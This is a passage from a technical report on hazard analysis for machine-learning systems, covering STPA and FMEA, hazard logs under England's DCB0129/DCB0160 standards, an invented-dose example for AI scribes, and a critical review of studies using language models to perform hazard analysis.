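| Monitoring | The car saves its images whenever the driver brakes for a person before the program does, and the team counts late marks by condition |

The limit on late detections should be based on how often the resulting loss is acceptable, not on what the network achieves. Suppose the manufacturer accepts at most one late detection in an emergency per 100 million km, and someone steps into the car's path about once every 100,000 km. About 1,000 emergencies then occur per 100 million km, and the network may be late in at most one of them.

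The limit determines how many test encounters are needed. As with test driving, supporting a limit of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 encounters without a late detection. Testing four kinds of people in four kinds of light gives 16 conditions, each needing its own 3,000 encounters, for a total of about 48,000. Relaxing the limit to 1 in 100 would reduce the total to about 4,800 but allow ten times as many late detections. A team that can't run the larger test should record the weaker limit, so that whoever approves the car knows what the evidence supports.

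### What an average hides

Teams often lose the connection to the hazard when they write the detector requirement as "at least 99% accuracy". In a test of 1,000 encounters with 30 images each, a network could fail to detect ten of the people in any of their images and still meet that requirement, but the car wouldn't brake for those ten.

Those ten people may have something in common, like the construction worker whom SMIRK kept missing. The detector requirement in the table therefore counts encounters instead of images, specifies a distance, and applies to each condition separately.

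The tests still cover only the 16 conditions that someone listed. None of these includes a man carrying a sheet of plywood, so the tests can't reveal a problem with how the car responds to him. Monitoring might reveal it if the driver brakes for him before the car does, but the car saves no data if he jumps clear and the driver never notices him.

### Keeping the links

Traceability means that someone can follow each requirement back to its loss and forward to its test. It matters most when the design changes. Suppose the car gets the slower processor from the process FMEA, which handles five images a second instead of ten. The detector must then make its first mark at about 25 m. An engineer who follows the links will find that the detector requirement has changed and that the old test, at 22 m, doesn't show that the new requirement is met.

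*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams commonly keep these links in Word or Excel. The links multiply quickly. With four kinds of unsafe control action per command and four kinds of loss scenario per unsafe control action, a small system with 20 commands could have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. Raeisdanaei and colleagues instead store each loss, hazard and scenario as a linked object in program code. In one example, the code raises an error when a software component has no safety responsibility attached. This check finds missing links but can't detect wrong ones, so someone still has to check that the 22 m is right.

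### Designing controls around an unreliable model

A hazard usually has several possible controls, and safety engineers prefer them in a fixed order: eliminate the hazard, prevent it, detect it in time to act, and only then warn people about it. In the example of the child who runs out from behind a parked van, offering the function only on motorways closed to pedestrians would eliminate the hazard. Driving at 30 km/h beside parked vehicles would help prevent it, and a radar could detect a child the network misses. A dashboard message telling drivers to watch for children comes last, because it works only if the driver reads it, remembers it and reacts in under a second. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance from the UK medical device regulator, likewise calls warnings "the lowest level of risk reduction".

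In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) argue that developers of machine-learning products should treat the model as an unreliable component and design controllers around it. They think most research focuses on improving the model and neglects safeguards, user interfaces and human oversight, where ordinary software engineers can do the most. Their constraints allow for a model that is sometimes wrong. For example, the system must not produce faulty information, or must warn the user if it does. A controller can then prevent the hazard, make it less likely, reduce the chance that it causes a loss, or limit the severity of the loss.

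Their example is a chat assistant that recommends hiking trails. Using suggestions from a language model, they listed 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. They got 10 to 15 possible controllers for each hazard they explored, then worked out designs for three: poor personalisation, no central monitoring, and no way for users to withdraw consent.

The monitoring design shows why controllers need analysis too. At first it was a dashboard, but nothing ensured that anyone would look at it, notice a problem, or keep checking it after too many notifications. Hong and colleagues added automatic alerts, a process for eliminating false alerts, and a person who checks in with the operator every month.

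Hong and colleagues' choice of hazards weakens their case. Their list of 50 includes recommending trails in hazardous conditions, which could kill a walker, but they left that one undeveloped. "The system lacks a centralized dashboard" isn't really a hazard, because it describes a missing solution and so suggests only one fix. The trail hazard would have been a better demonstration. Ordinary code could remove closed trails from the list of trails before the model receives it, then reject any answer that names a trail not on that list. The model could be wrong as often as before without sending anyone up a closed trail. Their position paper reports no test of the proposed controllers, so how well the controllers would work is unknown.

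### What goes in a hazard log

A hazard log has one entry for each hazard. The entry records the hazard, its causes, the harm it could do, the existing controls, a risk rating, any further controls, the rating with those in place, evidence that the controls work, an owner and a status. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires suppliers to the health service to show each hazard in the log from detection to monitoring, with version control or timestamps.

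Recording dates and versions helps when someone finds an error years later. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues) mentions a fault in QRISK2, a calculator of heart disease risk. Clinicians had to review patients who had received wrong scores over seven years. Without a record of which version was in use and when, nobody could tell which patients to call back.

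The two ratings also depend on which controls a team counts. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2026) reports that users of the English template interpret "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls" in many different ways. Safehand, a consultancy, says the question comes up on every one of the 25 or more courses it runs each year. A team that rates the initial risk as if the product had no safeguards will show a bigger improvement than one that counts existing safeguards, even if both end up with the same product. Teams should therefore record the controls they assumed for each rating.

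One person should own the whole log and have enough authority to delay a release. Each control also needs an owner who can fix it. They should reopen an entry when something it relies on changes:

| Event | What may no longer hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Test results from the old version | The network improves at night but gets worse at recognising children |
| A supplier's new model | Test results, and any settings adjusted to the old model | Software that used to leave gaps in a doctor's notes starts filling them |
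| New users | Assumptions about who uses the system and on whom | A clinic starts using speech software with patients who have speech disorders |
| An incident or near miss | The likelihood rating, and perhaps the list of causes | A driver brakes for the man with the plywood |

A supplier's model update is the easiest of these events to miss, because the product can look the same afterwards. NHS England's letter *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) therefore tells health service leaders to secure contractual rights to monitor performance and manage changes, including when the AI model is updated.

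### England's two standards

Two standards cover health software in England. DCB0129 applies to the companies that make it, and DCB0160 to the hospitals and other organisations that use it. Both require a clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, and both lead to a safety case with a hazard log. The maker can use one DCB0129 safety case for all its customers, but each customer has to do its own DCB0160 assessment, because the maker doesn't know how a particular hospital's staff will use the product. At RDaSH, an NHS trust, the safety officer runs workshops to identify hazards and makes sure people from operational services and health informatics attend.

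Neither standard has changed since 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* lists the current versions as 4.2 and 3.2. The review followed 11 focus groups in 2025, all of which identified gaps, including in the governance of AI. The groups wanted to keep the standards mandatory and considered the checks on compliance too weak. According to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, a public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026. NHS England plans to publish a response setting out how it proposes to revise the standards.

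Since July 2025, organisations must comply with new information standards instead of only having "regard to" them, and since February 2026 the duty can extend to IT providers. But NHS England says the weaker duty still applies to the 2018 versions, so the usual description of these standards as "mandatory" overstates the current legal duty.

The standards use a five-by-five risk matrix. NHS England's *111 Referral Standard* defines its five likelihood bands in words, from "very low" (a negligible possibility) to "very high" (certain or almost certain). The top severity band, "catastrophic", includes the death of more than one patient, while a single death is classed as "major", the next band down.

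### A note with an invented dose

An ambient scribe transcribes a consultation and uses a language model to write the clinical note from the transcript. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists inaccurate output and automation bias among the risks. It tells organisations to keep a hazard log, audit the notes, and have users review and approve each output before anyone acts on it. It gives no figure for invented doses, so the ratings and rates here are illustrative.

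| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A patient's record contains a dose that nobody prescribed |
| Example | The doctor says "carry on with the methotrexate", which the patient takes once a week. The note says "10 mg daily" |
| Causes | The language model fills a gap with a plausible dose, or the speech software hears "fifteen" as "fifty". The doctor then approves the note without noticing |
| Effect | Another doctor copies the dose into a prescription, and the overdose kills the patient |
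| Existing controls | The doctor reviews the note, and a pharmacist may question the prescription |
| Rating before | Severity major, likelihood medium |
| Further controls | For current medicines, ordinary software copies the dose from the prescribing record. For new ones, it leaves the dose blank unless the transcript contains it, and shows the doctor the matching sentence |
| Rating after | Severity major, likelihood low |
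| Evidence | 300 acted consultations in which nobody states a dose, and a monthly audit of 400 notes against their recordings |
| Owner | The hospital's clinical safety officer |
| Status | Open until the tests are complete. Reopens with every new model, new clinic or reported wrong dose |

The further controls follow the order of preference. Copying the dose from the prescribing record removes the language model from that task, and checking new doses against the transcript prevents some of the model's errors. A banner saying "AI can make mistakes" would be easier to add, but it would rely entirely on the doctor to catch errors. The transcript check misses errors made by the speech software. If the software wrongly transcribes a dose as "fifty", the transcript and the note will contain the same wrong dose, so the audit has to use the recordings. The audit should also report results by group,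 since NHS England warns that scribes may work less well with some accents, dialects and speech disorders.

The likelihood rating depends on what the team counts. Suppose a hospital produces 200,000 notes a year, and one in 1,000 contains an invented dose. If doctors catch half of the 200 errors, 100 reach the record. If new controls stop 90% of the errors before doctors see them, 20 reach the doctors and 10 reach the record. An error reaching the record is then unlikely for any one note, but nearly certain to happen somewhere in the hospital this year. The log should state whether the rating is per note or per year for the whole hospital, and whether it covers the wrong note or the resulting harm. Doctors may also read less carefully once the software seems reliable. If they then catch only one error in five, 16 reach the record instead of 10.

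The severity rating is also less certain than it looks. A doctor's slip affects one patient, but a fault in a new model could put the same wrong dose in many patients' records, and several deaths would make the severity catastrophic.

The audit can't confirm the lower rating. A year of monthly audits covers 4,800 notes, and finding no wrong dose in them would support a claim of fewer than about one wrong dose in 1,600 notes, but the target is one in 20,000. The acted consultations test the controls better because they create the dangerous situation every time, but 300 clean results show only that the software fills the gap in fewer than about one case in 100.

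### Who checks the entry

For many scribes, no device regulator checks this work. Under MHRA guidance published on 29 July 2026, a scribe intended only to summarise a conversation for a clinician to review is not a medical device. The same is true of one that drafts entries for a patient's list of current medicines, where an invented dose could do the most harm. Under the earlier position, as the law firm Burges Salmon described it, scribes that produce summaries for medical use counted as devices. The English safety standards apply whether or not a scribe is a device, so safety depends more on the hazard log when no device regulator is involved.

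BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that the ruling dismayed doctors and patient advocates, who say it relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. The objection is strong, given how often wrong advice misled physicians in experiments. The regulator expects makers to reduce the risk of invented content through design before they turn to warnings. But for scribes that aren't devices, it gives guidance only on that classification and leaves their safe use to NHS England and the organisations that buy them.

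Many of those organisations have no safety case on record for the software they already use. Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025 and received figures from 178, which reported 14,747 deployments of digital tools. Among the deployments with data on safety cases, 17.3% had safety cases from both the maker and the user, and 70.1% had neither on record. In the median hospital trust, about a quarter of the tools had both. No central body monitors compliance.

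These figures cover all kinds of digital tools, so they don't show how scribes compare. The study's claim that more than 10,000 tools lack documented assurance seems to come from applying the 70.1% to all 14,747 deployments, although the organisations that gave enough data to calculate full compliance had only 9,292. Some tools may have had an assessment that nobody could find. But the researchers counted whether a safety case report existed, not how good it was, so a hospital that had ignored its hazard log since the supplier changed the model would still have counted as compliant.

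## Using language models to perform the analysis

Much of the work behind a hazard log is repetitive writing, and even a small system can need hundreds of entries. Language models can write these entries in seconds, so researchers have been testing since 2023 whether the models can also do the analysis. The models usually produce plausible hazards, but few of the studies measured how many hazards they missed.

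### Ways to divide the work

In the simplest approach, an engineer names the system and the method and asks for the whole analysis in one prompt. The prompt doesn't describe the design, so the model tends to analyse a typical system. For the pedestrian-braking car, it might list "sensor failure", but it would have no information about the brake program's assumption that everyone is 1.7 m tall.

An engineer can instead prompt for one step at a time and correct each answer before moving on, which stops an early mistake from spreading to later steps. But a reviewer will find it much easier to check the existing rows than to think of missing ones.

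In a third arrangement, ordinary software creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and kind of unsafe control action (UCA). The model has to fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't skip a kind. However, the software creates slots only for the controllers and commands that someone has listed, so a full table looks complete even if some are missing. The STPA of the car also found seven UCAs for "brake", but a table with one slot for each of the four kinds would hold only four.

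### The first experiments

In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) used ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3, for part of an STPA of a water heater. They described three increasingly complex versions of the heater to ChatGPT and asked it 78 yes-or-no questions, such as whether opening a valve too early could heat the outgoing water above 90°C. They then classified every word of the answers as correct and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect.

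About 64% of the answers contained something useful, but only 35% of the words were useful. The share of incorrect words rose from 11% for the simplest heater to 36% for the most complex. One ChatGPT answer included the incorrect claim that the inflow valve didn't affect the temperature, even though the incoming water has a cooling effect. Diemert and Weber found that even wrong explanations could give them new ideas.

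The researchers chose the questions themselves by combining each command with each guideword, so ChatGPT had little chance to leave anything out. They also told it that there were no dangerous events beyond those they had listed. In preliminary trials without that statement, it suggested others, such as the water freezing. The experiment therefore tested whether ChatGPT could judge a possible hazard it was given, which is easier than finding one.

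*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao et al., 2023) compared ChatGPT's results with published human analyses of an emergency braking system and a system for managing electricity demand. With a single prompt, ChatGPT found some new unsafe control actions (UCAs) but missed some that the human analysts had found. When prompted step by step, it found all of the human analysts' UCAs and added others, and the results were best when experts reviewed each step. The comparison does check for omissions, but it was an easy test because the published analysis had only four UCAs for the brake command.

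They also compared general instructions with a prompt that spelled out the parts of a UCA. The detailed prompt raised the share of correct answers by about six percentage points but produced 1.5 fewer correct UCAs per command, so a team that looked only at the share of correct answers would have chosen the prompt that found fewer hazards.

Other early results were mixed. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports that Charalampidou and colleagues found experts needed to correct about half of the UCAs from GPT-4. It also cites a test of four models on HAZOP in which only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, so the error rates are mainly of historical interest, but later studies have often reused the same measures.

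### Tools and workflows from 2025

Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o the control diagram of an aircraft's wheel brakes, taken from the STPA Handbook, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Reviewers rated 39 of the unsafe control actions and 49 of the scenarios as correct and useful.

The 98% success rate is hard to accept. The prompt also included hazards from unrelated systems in the handbook, and 22 of the scenarios were linked to those hazards. In one, a satellite communication error prevents the collection of scientific data. The reviewers rated all 22 as correct and useful, although the researchers had defined a scenario as incorrect if it didn't pertain to the system. Counting those 22 as incorrect would reduce the success rate to 54%. The researchers also acknowledge that GPT-4o may have seen the handbook during training.

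Better evidence came from a narrower task, in which the model decided which hazards could lead to which losses. Omissions are easy to count in this task because someone can check every hazard-loss pair. Across 75 pairs from five systems, the model found every link in the handbook and some that the handbook lacked, such as the link between exposing a non-patient to radiation and injuring a non-patient.

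In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and FRAM unaided. Both models failed to use systems thinking and to follow up on their own earlier outputs. Failing to follow up is serious in STPA because each step depends on the one before. If a model includes the driver in the control structure but omits the driver when it lists unsafe control actions (UCAs), every UCA it lists may be correct, but the list will contain none for the driver.

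*From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* describes a workflow that gives engineers more control. The model first expands a short account of the system into a fuller description and a set of requirements, which engineers review. After the review, it suggests hazards using safety documents that the software retrieves. In a small manufacturing example, this gave better results than an off-the-shelf model and took experts less time than a traditional workshop, but the list of hazards was less complete than one produced by experts alone. Safety teams most need the comparison with experts alone, but few of the other studies included it.

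### A tool that analysed itself

In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues describe a tool that creates the slots and has a model fill them. The tool then runs eight automatic checks for problems such as vague words and standards that aren't on a reference list. It won't produce a PDF or send an email until someone has fixed the errors or written down a reason for overriding them.

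Filling every slot covers only the commands in the control structure, which the model also generates. For the same emergency braking system, Llama 3.3 70B produced about 53 unsafe control actions (UCAs) and Claude Sonnet 4 about 152. At four slots per command, Llama apparently listed about 13 commands and Claude about 38. An engineer who saw only the shorter table would find every slot filled and could not tell from that whether commands were missing.

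The tool can also hide a missing answer. When DeepSeek-V3 returned cut-off text for eight slots, the software recorded them as "not applicable". It logged the substitution, but someone reading the table could easily mistake "not applicable" for the model's answer.

Tetteh and colleagues then applied STPA to this kind of tool, treating the model, the automatic checks and the engineer as controllers. The hazards included unrecorded calls to the model, an unnoticed change of model version, and a report sent out with unresolved errors. They published 29 principles from this work. Twenty-one cover the content of an analysis, such as making every constraint measurable, and eight cover how the tool is run, such as logging every call.

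They next had models analyse a description of the tool, and used keyword searches to count how many of the principles appeared in the results:

| Models | Principles in the prompt | Content principles found (of 21) | Running principles found (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | All 29 | 18 | 8 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | All 29 | 12 | 3 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | None | 14 | 6 |

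They conclude from the first two rows that the models' ability limits the result, not the wording of the principles. The third row makes this less convincing, because the weaker pair found twice as many running principles when the prompt contained none. Over three runs, it averaged 4.7 without the principles and 3.0 with them.

The stronger pair's score is weak evidence that the tool finds real hazards. The models were scored on principles included in their instructions, and keyword searches tend to find more matches in longer texts. With the weaker pair, expanding the tool's description from 66 words to 490 without adding components raised the count of running principles from four to eight.

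Wordiness can't be the whole explanation, because the same searches found almost nothing in analyses of an emergency braking system. The stronger pair also found all eight running principles when it analysed a code-review assistant whose description never mentioned logging or model versions, though the principles were again in the prompt.

The larger problem is that the researchers wrote the principles used to score the model. If they overlooked a hazard, it isn't among those principles, so a model that also overlooks it loses no points. Similarly, a tool could match every hazard that the car's designers listed and still miss the man carrying a sheet of plywood.

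Another experiment tested whether the principles improve a model's behaviour. The researchers wrote 20 requests meant to provoke bad practice, such as inventing a standard or skipping a kind of UCA. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average safety score rose from 1.03 with no principles to 1.85 with the 21 content principles, and the share of fully safe responses rose from 10% to 80%. General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest had almost no effect. This is good evidence for giving a model specific instructions, although the researchers wrote both the principles and the scoring rules, and no practising safety engineer has independently scored the responses.

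An exploratory run had suggested that models found all eight running principles only when given the fullest instructions. The researchers report that when they repeated the test with fixed settings, the advantage of the fullest instructions disappeared, and the prompt with no instructions produced the highest count. This matters for teams that use such tools, because someone who ran the analysis only once would have had no reason to doubt the first result.

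### Plausible hazards and missing ones

The largest recent test shows that a plausible description of a hazard can be far from a sound analysis. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 3,000 car-industry cases and tested nine models on it, including GPT-5.5. In every case a car produces drive force when it shouldn't, but the traffic situation differs. The models had to describe the hazard and rate the driver's exposure to the situation, the severity of the harm and how well people could control the car. A fixed table in ISO 26262 turns these three ratings into a safety level, and the lowest result, QM, means that no special safety requirement applies.

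Most models were very good at identifying who was at risk but poor at explaining how the malfunction would lead to harm in the given situation, where the best score was 0.20 out of 1. Wu and colleagues say that models generally describe hazardous events well, which is hard to reconcile with that score. In their error analysis, they found that models often left out critical details of the situation.

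The models also did poorly at assigning safety levels. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that gives rare and common levels equal weight. Younus and colleagues likewise report that language models give inconsistent scores for severity, occurrence and detection in FMEA.

Of the cases that needed a safety requirement, the models wrongly rated 41.0% as QM when asked to write out their reasoning, up from 14.9% when not asked. Yet at least six of the nine models assigned more levels correctly overall when they wrote out their reasoning. A company that chose its prompt by overall accuracy could therefore wrongly dismiss more hazards.

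Even this benchmark can't test whether a model would have thought of the malfunction itself, because the prompt supplied it. Most of this research has the same difficulty measuring what models miss. Suppose a model lists 50 hazards for the car and experts accept 45 of them. The acceptance rate is 90%, but if the car has 150 hazards, the model has missed 105. Experts can judge the listed hazards in an afternoon, but they have no complete list to check for omissions.

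Siddique argues that no one can verify before deployment that an analysis is complete. That is true of a real product, but researchers could still measure omissions in an experiment:

1. They choose systems that had incidents after release, using confidential records that the models are unlikely to have seen in training.
2. They give analysts only the design documents from before those incidents.
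3. They randomly assign teams to work without a model, to review a model's draft, or to do their own analysis before consulting a model. All teams get the same amount of time.
4. Assessors who don't know how each team worked check which of the later incidents its list would have covered.

The main result would be the share of incidents each group missed, with the most serious counted separately. If teams without a model missed 16 of 40 incidents and teams given a model's draft missed 20, the draft made the analysis worse, even if every hazard in it was correct. Companies may be reluctant to release incident records, so researchers could plant flaws in a design instead. That would be cheaper, but it would test only for flaws that somebody had already thought of.

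Comparing two independent lists also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. If one team finds 40 hazards, another finds 30 and 20 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60. The teams have found 50 between them, so about ten are missing. This doesn't work with two runs of the same model, which are likely to miss the same hazards. If each run lists 40 hazards and 38 are the same, the estimated total is about 42. The runs have found 42 between them, which suggests that nothing is missing.

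### Reviewing a draft

A draft can also change what its reviewers look for. Siddique describes four ways this could happen. Its categories shape what engineers think of as a hazard, and checking its entries leaves less time to search for other hazards. Engineers may doubt a hazard that the model didn't mention. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may allow less time for the analysis.

Suppose a system has 100 hazards, and engineers working alone would find 60 while a model would find 50. If they work separately and their misses are independent, the engineers find 30 of the 50 hazards the model missed, for a combined total of 80. If the engineers instead start from the model's draft and find only eight of the missing 50, the total is 58, fewer than the 60 they would find alone. The draft increases the total only if the engineers find more than ten of the hazards it lacks.

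It is unknown whether real reviewers do that badly. Siddique estimates that they spend 60% to 70% of their effort on checking the draft, but he hasn't measured this. The concern fits the research on automation bias. He also cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. As far as his summary shows, none of the consultants' work was hazard analysis, so the size of the effect may differ.

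Engineers can take a simple precaution before the question is settled. They do their own analysis first, then ask the model to find gaps or compare their list with one it produced separately. This saves less time than editing a model's draft, and engineers may still dismiss a good suggestion or drop a hazard that the model's output doesn't support. A more cautious team can search for hazards without the model and use it only for formatting, cross-references and checking links between hazards and losses, where a person can verify each answer.

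## What is known about adoption and effectiveness

A language model's list of hazards is hard to judge partly because nobody can be sure how good a human team's list is. Engineers have used FMEA and HAZOP for decades, but the published direct comparisons of FMEA and STPA are small and mostly measure how much each method produces.

### What would count as proof

The best evidence that a hazard analysis method works would be fewer accidents. Rismani and colleagues write that safety engineering has significantly reduced accidents in fields such as aerospace and medical devices. But those industries also changed their technology, training and regulation, so nobody can attribute the improvement to any one method.

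A trial could separate these causes, but it would have to be very large. Suppose each team in a company has one serious accident every ten years, and STPA would halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 470 team-years with STPA and 470 without it. With 20 teams in each group, that would take more than 23 years.

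Researchers can compare methods more quickly by counting the hazards that one finds and another misses. Someone still has to check that those hazards are real and serious, and that the team hasn't split one hazard into several. The time each method takes also matters, because a team could spend the time saved by a faster method on testing.

If two analysts apply the same method to the same design and list very different hazards, the choice of analyst may matter more than the choice of method. A study with only one analyst per method can't separate the two effects.

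### An experiment with students

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA. They randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis, and then wrote a joint list of safety requirements for the software.

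| Average result | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all reported requirements | 23.1% | 32.6% | 44.3% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time | 88 min | 94 min | 116 min |

The differences in the first row were statistically significant. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first row "recall", which normally means the share of the real items that a search finds. They calculated it by dividing the number of requirements from one method by the number from all three. The averages add up to 100%, so either the lists had nothing in common or requirements on two lists were counted twice. The figure is each method's share of everything the students wrote down. It doesn't measure how many necessary requirements a method missed, and a long STPA list lowers the other two methods'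 scores. The researchers also don't describe any check on whether the requirements were correct.

The count of types in the second row is harder to inflate, because splitting one requirement into three doesn't add a new type. STPA's lead over FMEA was small on this count. The researchers also took their types partly from Leveson's classification of control flaws, which may have favoured STPA, the method she developed.

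STPA produced about 36% more requirements than FMEA but took 23% longer, so it produced only about 10% more per minute. But the STPA groups used nearly all of their two hours and might have found more with extra time.

The experiment can't show whether analysts agree, because no two groups applied the same method to the same system. Its nine group reports are also a small basis for a general conclusion.

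The researchers hypothesized that STPA would do best. They piloted the experiment on three colleagues who knew STPA well, one of whom was developing software for it. Abdulkhaleq also wrote a book on fitting STPA into software development. The researchers took precautions, such as not telling the students the hypotheses, but the experiment would be more convincing if independent experts had judged the requirements without knowing which method produced them.

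*A controlled experiment on component fault trees* scored the correctness of solutions by 18 people from industry and academia, who used ordinary fault trees and a newer component-based version on aviation tasks. The number of correct or incorrect solutions did not differ significantly between the two versions. However, the experiment tested how well people could model a system, which is easier to mark than a search for unknown hazards.

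### FMEA and STPA on a collision-avoidance system

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, studied a system much like the pedestrian-braking car. The system uses radar and a camera to detect obstacles, warns the driver, and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. One researcher had already analysed it with STPA. A second, who had not reviewed those results, then carried out an FMEA from the same documents. The researchers estimated that the two analyses took about the same time.

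The detailed list contains 30 hazards. FMEA missed 11 of them, STPA missed eight, and the other 11 were found with both. The published diagram instead shows nine hazards found only with STPA, eight found only with FMEA and 13 found with both. The counts seem to differ because two of the STPA hazards each matched two rows of the FMEA, and the diagram's 13 is a count of FMEA rows.

This result conflicts with the STPA Handbook's claim that STPA finds everything the older methods do. Sulaman and colleagues point out that people who helped develop STPA carried out the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA. In one of those comparisons, Fleming and colleagues analysed a procedure for aircraft changing altitude over the ocean and found 19 safety requirements missing from two official documents. Those extra requirements may well be useful, but STPA's developers are probably better at using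 it than most engineers.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed. STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 19, with 11 in common, so the estimated total is 22 × 19 ÷ 11 = 38. The two analyses found 30 between them, which leaves about eight that neither found. The number would be higher if working from the same description led both analysts to miss the same hazards.

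Sulaman and colleagues conclude that FMEA and STPA gave similar results, though STPA identified causes in more detail. FMEA found about as many software errors as STPA in their comparison, although STPA's supporters say it is especially good at finding them. Only FMEA included a step for ranking the hazards.

The STPA had weaknesses. Neither analysis found any hazards involving human error, which the researchers think may be because the system has little human input. But the system warns a driver, who can brake or press harder during automatic braking, so a team using France's questions would probably have found some. The STPA also rated a missing warning as "negligible" because the automatic brakes should still prevent a collision, although the STPA Handbook rejects that reasoning. The study is therefore a poor test of STPA done well, though it may fairly represent how newcomers use it.

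Even the amount of overlap depended on judgement, because the researcher who had done the STPA decided which findings matched, and the second researcher then added one more match. Each method had only one analyst, so the differences could also come from the analysts, and two people doing STPA separately might have disagreed just as much.

### Google's experience with STPA

Google provides the most detailed account in this report of STPA in use at a large software company. Its site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, use STPA to look for causes of outages. Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss describe their experience in an article for USENIX, a computing association.

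#### The 2021 outage

Google sets quotas for the computing resources that some of its internal software can use. A separate program monitors this use and automatically reduces a quota if the software consistently needs less. In STPA terms, the program is a controller, and one of its unsafe control actions is reducing a quota below what the software needs.

In 2021, the program received incorrect feedback about a critical service and calculated a quota far below the service's actual use. It waited several weeks before making the change so that someone could intervene, but nobody did because nobody received a notification. The program then reduced the quota and caused a significant outage.

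The engineers had paid close attention to how the program calculated quotas, but they understood less about where its usage figures came from. Testing only the calculation would have revealed no fault, because the program responded correctly to the number it received. The delay was also useless as a safeguard without a way to tell people about the pending change.

The incident illustrates STPA well but is weak evidence that the method predicts outages. The USENIX article reports that the feedback scenario "quickly jumped out" during the analysis, but doesn't make clear whether the engineers did that analysis before the outage. Faulty feedback is much easier to find when engineers already know it caused an accident.

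Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that analyses of some of Google's most complex systems took engineer-weeks each and found hundreds of scenarios before they caused outages. They don't report how many of those scenarios would have happened, or how many another method would have found in the same time. The figures are Google's own, and they were promoting a method their company had chosen.

#### Analysing a design before building it

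A smaller case is better evidence because the engineers did the analysis in advance. In the Google podcast *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein describes a proposed program for adding road closures to Google Maps. The program would compare each new file of closures with the previous one and add any differences to the map's database. Everyone who had looked at the design approved it.

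Klein asked the developers for an hour and a half and found three flaws with them. One could leave a closed road open on the map:

1. A new file lists a street closed for a parade.
2. The program tries to add the closure to the database, but every attempt fails.
3. The next file still lists the closure, so it matches the previous file.
4. The program finds no difference and never tries again.

The program relied on the previous file matching the map, so its process model was wrong. A design review could have found the same flaw, but the earlier reviewers missed it.

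Five engineers examined about 20% of the control structure and spent about 27 hours in total finding and fixing seven flaws, or about four hours per flaw. The fixes were quick because the engineers only had to rewrite the design document. The result is impressive, but a fair comparison would be with an ordinary design review that also took 27 hours.

Google rarely completes an STPA. Klein says teams usually stop after about a fifth of the work because they have already found so much to fix. They choose what to fix partly by cost, whereas Snover says a team using the original method is supposed to deal with every problem. Google's approach makes sense for a map, where an engineer can correct most mistakes later. But its success is evidence for a shortened version of STPA, and little evidence of how complete a full analysis would be. A team that stopped after a fifth of the work on an aircraft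 could miss a fatal hazard in the rest.

#### Teaching the method

Training has been harder. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that the company began in 2021 with a class of 40. The instructors used examples such as the Mars Polar Lander, but the engineers didn't see how these applied to software. Examples from Google's own systems worked better.

The instructors next tried a two-day workshop on control structures alone. Each of the seven participants brought a different system, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about them all to give useful advice. Participants found it especially hard to choose how much detail to include in their diagrams. A diagram of every software component would be too complicated to analyse, but one with too few boxes could hide an important controller.

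A later three-day workshop covered the whole method. Registration filled within days, but only about half of the registrants came, and most attendees didn't try STPA on their own systems afterward. Holthaus responded with short tutorials to attract the most motivated people, and recorded lessons and homework to help them start.

The students in the Stuttgart experiment had two hours of training in STPA, while Google's engineers still needed expert help after two days on one part of it. The experiment may therefore underestimate what experienced analysts can do with STPA, but it may be a reasonable guide to what a company would get from a short course.

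Google could test STPA's effectiveness better than most organisations, because its teams have outages far more often than aircraft crash. It could offer an STPA to randomly chosen teams, give other teams the same number of hours for ordinary design reviews, and compare the two groups' later outages. Comparing volunteers with everyone else would be misleading, since the teams most eager to learn STPA may already be more careful. Google currently describes itself as "exploring" STAMP.

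### Adoption by AI developers

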